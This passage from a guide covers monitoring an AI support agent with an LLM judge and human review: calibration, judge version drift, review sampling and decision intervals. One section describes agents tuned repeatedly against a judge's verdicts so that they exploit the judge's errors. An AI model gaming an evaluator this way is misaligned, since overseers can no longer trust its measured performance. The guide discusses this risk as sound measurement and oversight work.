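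Fiedler recommends estimating the net detection rate separately for each model and sharing labels only if the difference is small relative to its uncertainty, though he adds that passing this check isn't enough to justify sharing. For example, the net detection rate of the support agent's judge would fall only from 0.75 to 0.73, too small a change for the check to detect reliably. Even a direct comparison of the false-flag rates would need about 2,200 good runs from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. By then, the human grades alone would give each version's failure rate to within about 0.75 percentage points.

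It makes more sense to assume that the judge treats the versions differently. The team can randomly assign customers to the two versions during the same week, draw 400 random runs from each for human review, and mix them in the same batches, with the version hidden from reviewers. It then calculates a separate prediction-powered estimate for each version. In this example, both estimates would average 3.45%, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.2 points. Sampling runs for review according to the judge's verdict would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points. That is still too wide to detect a one-point rise, but the judge's errors can no longer create an apparent difference between the versions.

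### Pinterest's shared calibration

Pinterest runs too many experiments to label each one separately. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies one set of labels to about 100 experiments a day. The system has been in use since January 2026 and measures how many views go to a category of content, such as AI-generated images.

An existing classifier gives every image a score from 0 to 1, and the system divides the scores into bands. A language model labels a sample from the whole site, which shows what share of the views in each band really belongs to the category. For each group of users in an experiment, the system then calculates

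estimated share = Σ (share of the group's views in a band × share of that band in the category)

Only the first factor comes from the experiment, so a new experiment needs no new labels.

Pinterest compared these estimates with direct labelling by the language model in about 300 audits. The system's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time. Some misses are expected because the direct estimate also has sampling error.

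Estimates of the differences between groups were less accurate. In an experiment that filtered out two categories, direct labelling found reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points, while the shared calibration gave 1.03 and 0.49. The paper says all four of the system's estimates of the category shares fell within the direct estimates' intervals, but its table shows one slightly outside (0.87%, against an interval of 0.91% to 1.11%).

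The system can also detect small changes. In another experiment, direct labelling gave 3.83% for one group and 3.67% for the other, which could easily be chance. The shared calibration gave a similar difference of 0.16 points, which was in the same direction so consistently from day to day that the result was highly significant. But every day's estimate used the same calibration, so an error that affected one group more than the other would repeat each day. The daily results therefore show convincingly that the two groups saw a different mix of scores, but they show a different amount of the category only if the calibration is right for both groups.

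Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. An image with a given score may be more likely to be AI-generated if it appears under art than under home decor. The audits also can't reveal errors in the language model's labels, because both methods rely on them.

This design suits experiments that change which content people see. A new agent version changes the work itself, and with it the failure rates among flagged and passed runs. For the old version of the support agent, 36% of flagged runs and 0.75% of passed runs had failed. If the team applied those figures to the new version with more false flags, it would estimate a failure rate of 4.1% when the true rate was 3.45%. If the new version failed twice as often and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the team would estimate 4.4% when the true rate was 6.9%. The team could still use a shared calibration to study a change to which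 requests reach the agent.

### When the judge model changes

A newer judge model may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, and its scores may agree with human scores more or less closely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on essay scoring. Severity shifted in all five pairs, and agreement with human scores clearly changed in four. Agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6.

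Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Each update went wrong in a different way:

| Update | What happened to the scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | They became more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | The ranking of the proposals changed | Rescore old work with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
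| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral judge still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its explanations might not have noticed the problem. The same model scored code reviews without collapsing this way, so a judge that works in one field may fail in another.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. When they tried this on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions put 12.5% of 48 test proposals on opposite sides of the pass mark. On a larger set, the figure was 33%, and recalibration reduced it only to 19%. The small test correctly showed that the new judge needed recalibrating, but it greatly understated how many verdicts would change.

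A pass/fail judge has no scoring scale that could shift, so the support team can count changed verdicts instead. It could keep a fixed set of 100 failed and 300 good runs and have both judges grade them. If the new judge flags six more good runs and keeps all the old flags, its false-flag rate is two percentage points higher than the old judge's. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. Using the same runs makes this test much more sensitive than comparing two separate samples. The old judge should also grade the set twice, because some verdicts change even when the same model grades the same run again.

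The team should repeat this check regularly, even if it hasn't changed anything, because a provider can update a model without announcing it. Li mixed old, human-graded items into a stream of new ones. Since the old items never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. Li tested the method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 old items and one inserted after every five new ones, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 old items, inserted a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

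A small set can also lead the team to blame the agent for a change in the judge. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, the monitor with 50 items wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in one test and 58 of 60 in the other. With 200 items, those counts fell to zero and five. Li also tested the common practice of running an uncorrected significance test after every new item. On one dataset where nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. The sequential methods described earlier avoid this problem.

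### Agents tuned towards the judge's score

Engineers often use the judge's verdicts to improve the agent, which can make those verdicts a poor measure of the improved agent. Drawing on several months of running such systems, Wahi argues that repeated tuning exploits the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested a related use of judges on 748 tables. Over eight rounds, a model copied each table, received a judge's feedback and tried again. An exact comparison with the correct table showed that some later attempts were better. But almost none of the methods that used the judge's verdict to choose an attempt reliably beat picking one at random on both datasets.

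Zhang and Yang checked whether six rounds of revision had tailored proposals to one particular judge, and found no large effect. Their test used 40 proposals, so it couldn't rule out a smaller one. The risk of tailoring work to a judge probably depends on how long and how directly the team tunes against that judge. A team can limit the risk by using one judge for tuning and another for measurement. The team still needs fresh human grades for the tuned version, because the two judges may share a weakness.

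### A weekly routine

Once the rule and the judge are in place, the support team could repeat these steps each week:

1. Each night, the judge grades the day's runs. A program draws runs for review, 400 over the week, and records each one's chance of selection.
2. The judge regrades the fixed set of 400 old runs, and an engineer checks how many verdicts have changed since the previous week.
3. After a few days, when refunds have settled, reviewers grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The batch also includes about 20 old runs with settled grades, as a check on the reviewers.
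4. A second reviewer grades 100 of the 400 runs, chosen at random, and someone settles the disagreements.
5. An analyst combines that week's human grades and judge verdicts into an estimate with an interval. The report gives the number of reviews and failures, any undecided runs, and the versions of the agent, judge and rule.

With support workers and the small judge model, this would cost about $4,200 a week at the rates assumed earlier. People writing the judge's prompts should not use the fixed set, or the judge will gradually become tuned to it. Luo and Gao keep a static set for testing new judges and a separate one that they refresh with recently settled cases.

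One week of human grades is enough to detect only large changes. With 400 random reviews a week, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a week-to-week rise in the failure rate only if it went from 3.45% to about 8% or more. The judge's flag count is sensitive to much smaller changes, but the team can't tell from it whether the agent or the judge caused them.

Pooling four weeks gives 1,600 reviews and reduces the standard error from 0.91 to about 0.46 points. This works only if the agent hasn't changed. If the failure rate were 3.45% for three weeks and a new version doubled it in the fourth, the pooled estimate would be about 4.3%. The team might approve the next stage because that is below 5%, although the current agent fails in 6.9% of runs. Pooling should therefore start again with each new version. If traffic is growing, each week's estimate should also be weighted by its number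 of runs, or the early weeks, which have fewer runs, will have too much influence.

### When the failure rate suddenly rises

False flags tend to inflate the measured rate of a rare problem, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have investigated it. At Pinterest, the system relabels the same sampled items, and experts examine the positive results that affect the estimate most. If the experts confirm that the labeller was wrong, the team re-estimates the labeller's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

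Suppose the support team's judge usually flags 7.6% of runs, but this week it flags 9.5%. The team should first have the judge regrade some of last week's runs. If it flags more of them than it did last week, the judge has changed, and the team can go back to the old version or recalibrate the new one.

If the old verdicts haven't changed, reviewers can read 100 random runs from this week's flags for $750. Normally, about 36 of them would be real failures. That number would be about 29 if the judge is misreading something new in the agent's replies, or about 51 if the agent's failure rate has really risen to about 6%. Counts of 29 and 51 are far enough apart that 100 reviews would usually show which of the two has happened.

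A rise in the combined estimate needs a different check, because a few runs may have caused it. When the team selects runs for review by the judge's verdict, each extra failure found among the reviewed runs that the judge passed adds about 0.34 points to the estimated failure rate, so three add about one point. Experts should read those failures first, but they also need to check some of the apparently good runs, because looking only for wrongly failed runs can only lower the estimate.

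If the rise is real, the team can compare refunds, new customers and agent versions to find where it began. The team can pause the rollout before it has a precise answer.

### Meta's repeated audits

By the last of the four audits that Luo and Gao report, the judges' net detection rates had reached 0.55 for agent faults and 0.69 for missing business information. Human reviewers working with the judges' help scored 0.61 and 0.55 in the same audit, slightly better than the judges alone on agent faults but worse on missing information.

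A separate series followed one agent in one region for four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate for faults by the agent rose by 0.55, and the human reviewers improved on every measure, by 0.11 to 0.16. Over the next ten weeks, most results barely moved, but the judge lost about two-fifths of its gain in detecting missing information. Meta was also testing its reviewers every two weeks and reassigned more than 70 of them. When the audits showed a drop in quality, Meta investigated both the people and the judge. On one product, this raised the share of failures caught from 58% to 80%.

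These audits are good evidence that the measurements became more accurate, but they can't show why, because Meta changed several things at once. To find out whether a new prompt helps, a team could grade the same runs with the old and new prompts and compare both sets of grades with blind human grades.

Improving a judge also makes its new results hard to compare with its old ones. If the support team's judge went from catching 60% of failures to catching 80%, with the same false-flag rate, its flag rate would rise from 6.9% to 7.6%, and the agent would look worse even if its work hadn't changed. The team should have the new judge regrade earlier weeks, or at least mark the change on the chart.

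### When the interval is too wide to decide

Suppose the company's limit is a 5% failure rate, and a stage ends with 14 failures in 400 random reviews. The estimate is 3.5%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 5.8%, so the team should report that it can't yet tell whether the agent meets the limit. Reporting "no significant problem found" would be misleading, because the sample could easily have missed one.

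It also helps to convert the interval into a number of failures at the next stage. If the rollout would grow to 100,000 similar runs a week, the agent might fail in 2,100 to 5,800 of them. A manager may accept that if most failures are minor, or refuse if many involve money.

The report should also explain how the team could reach a decision. If the agent stayed the same for four weeks and the team found 55 failures in 1,600 reviews, the interval would be 2.7% to 4.4%, which is below the limit. The team could keep the rollout at its current size until then, provided it had planned this second look in advance. Or it could pay for the extra 1,200 reviews now, which would cost $9,000 with support workers or $45,000 with specialists. If the doubt is mainly about refunds, the team could widen the rollout for other requests and have a person approve each refund in the meantime.
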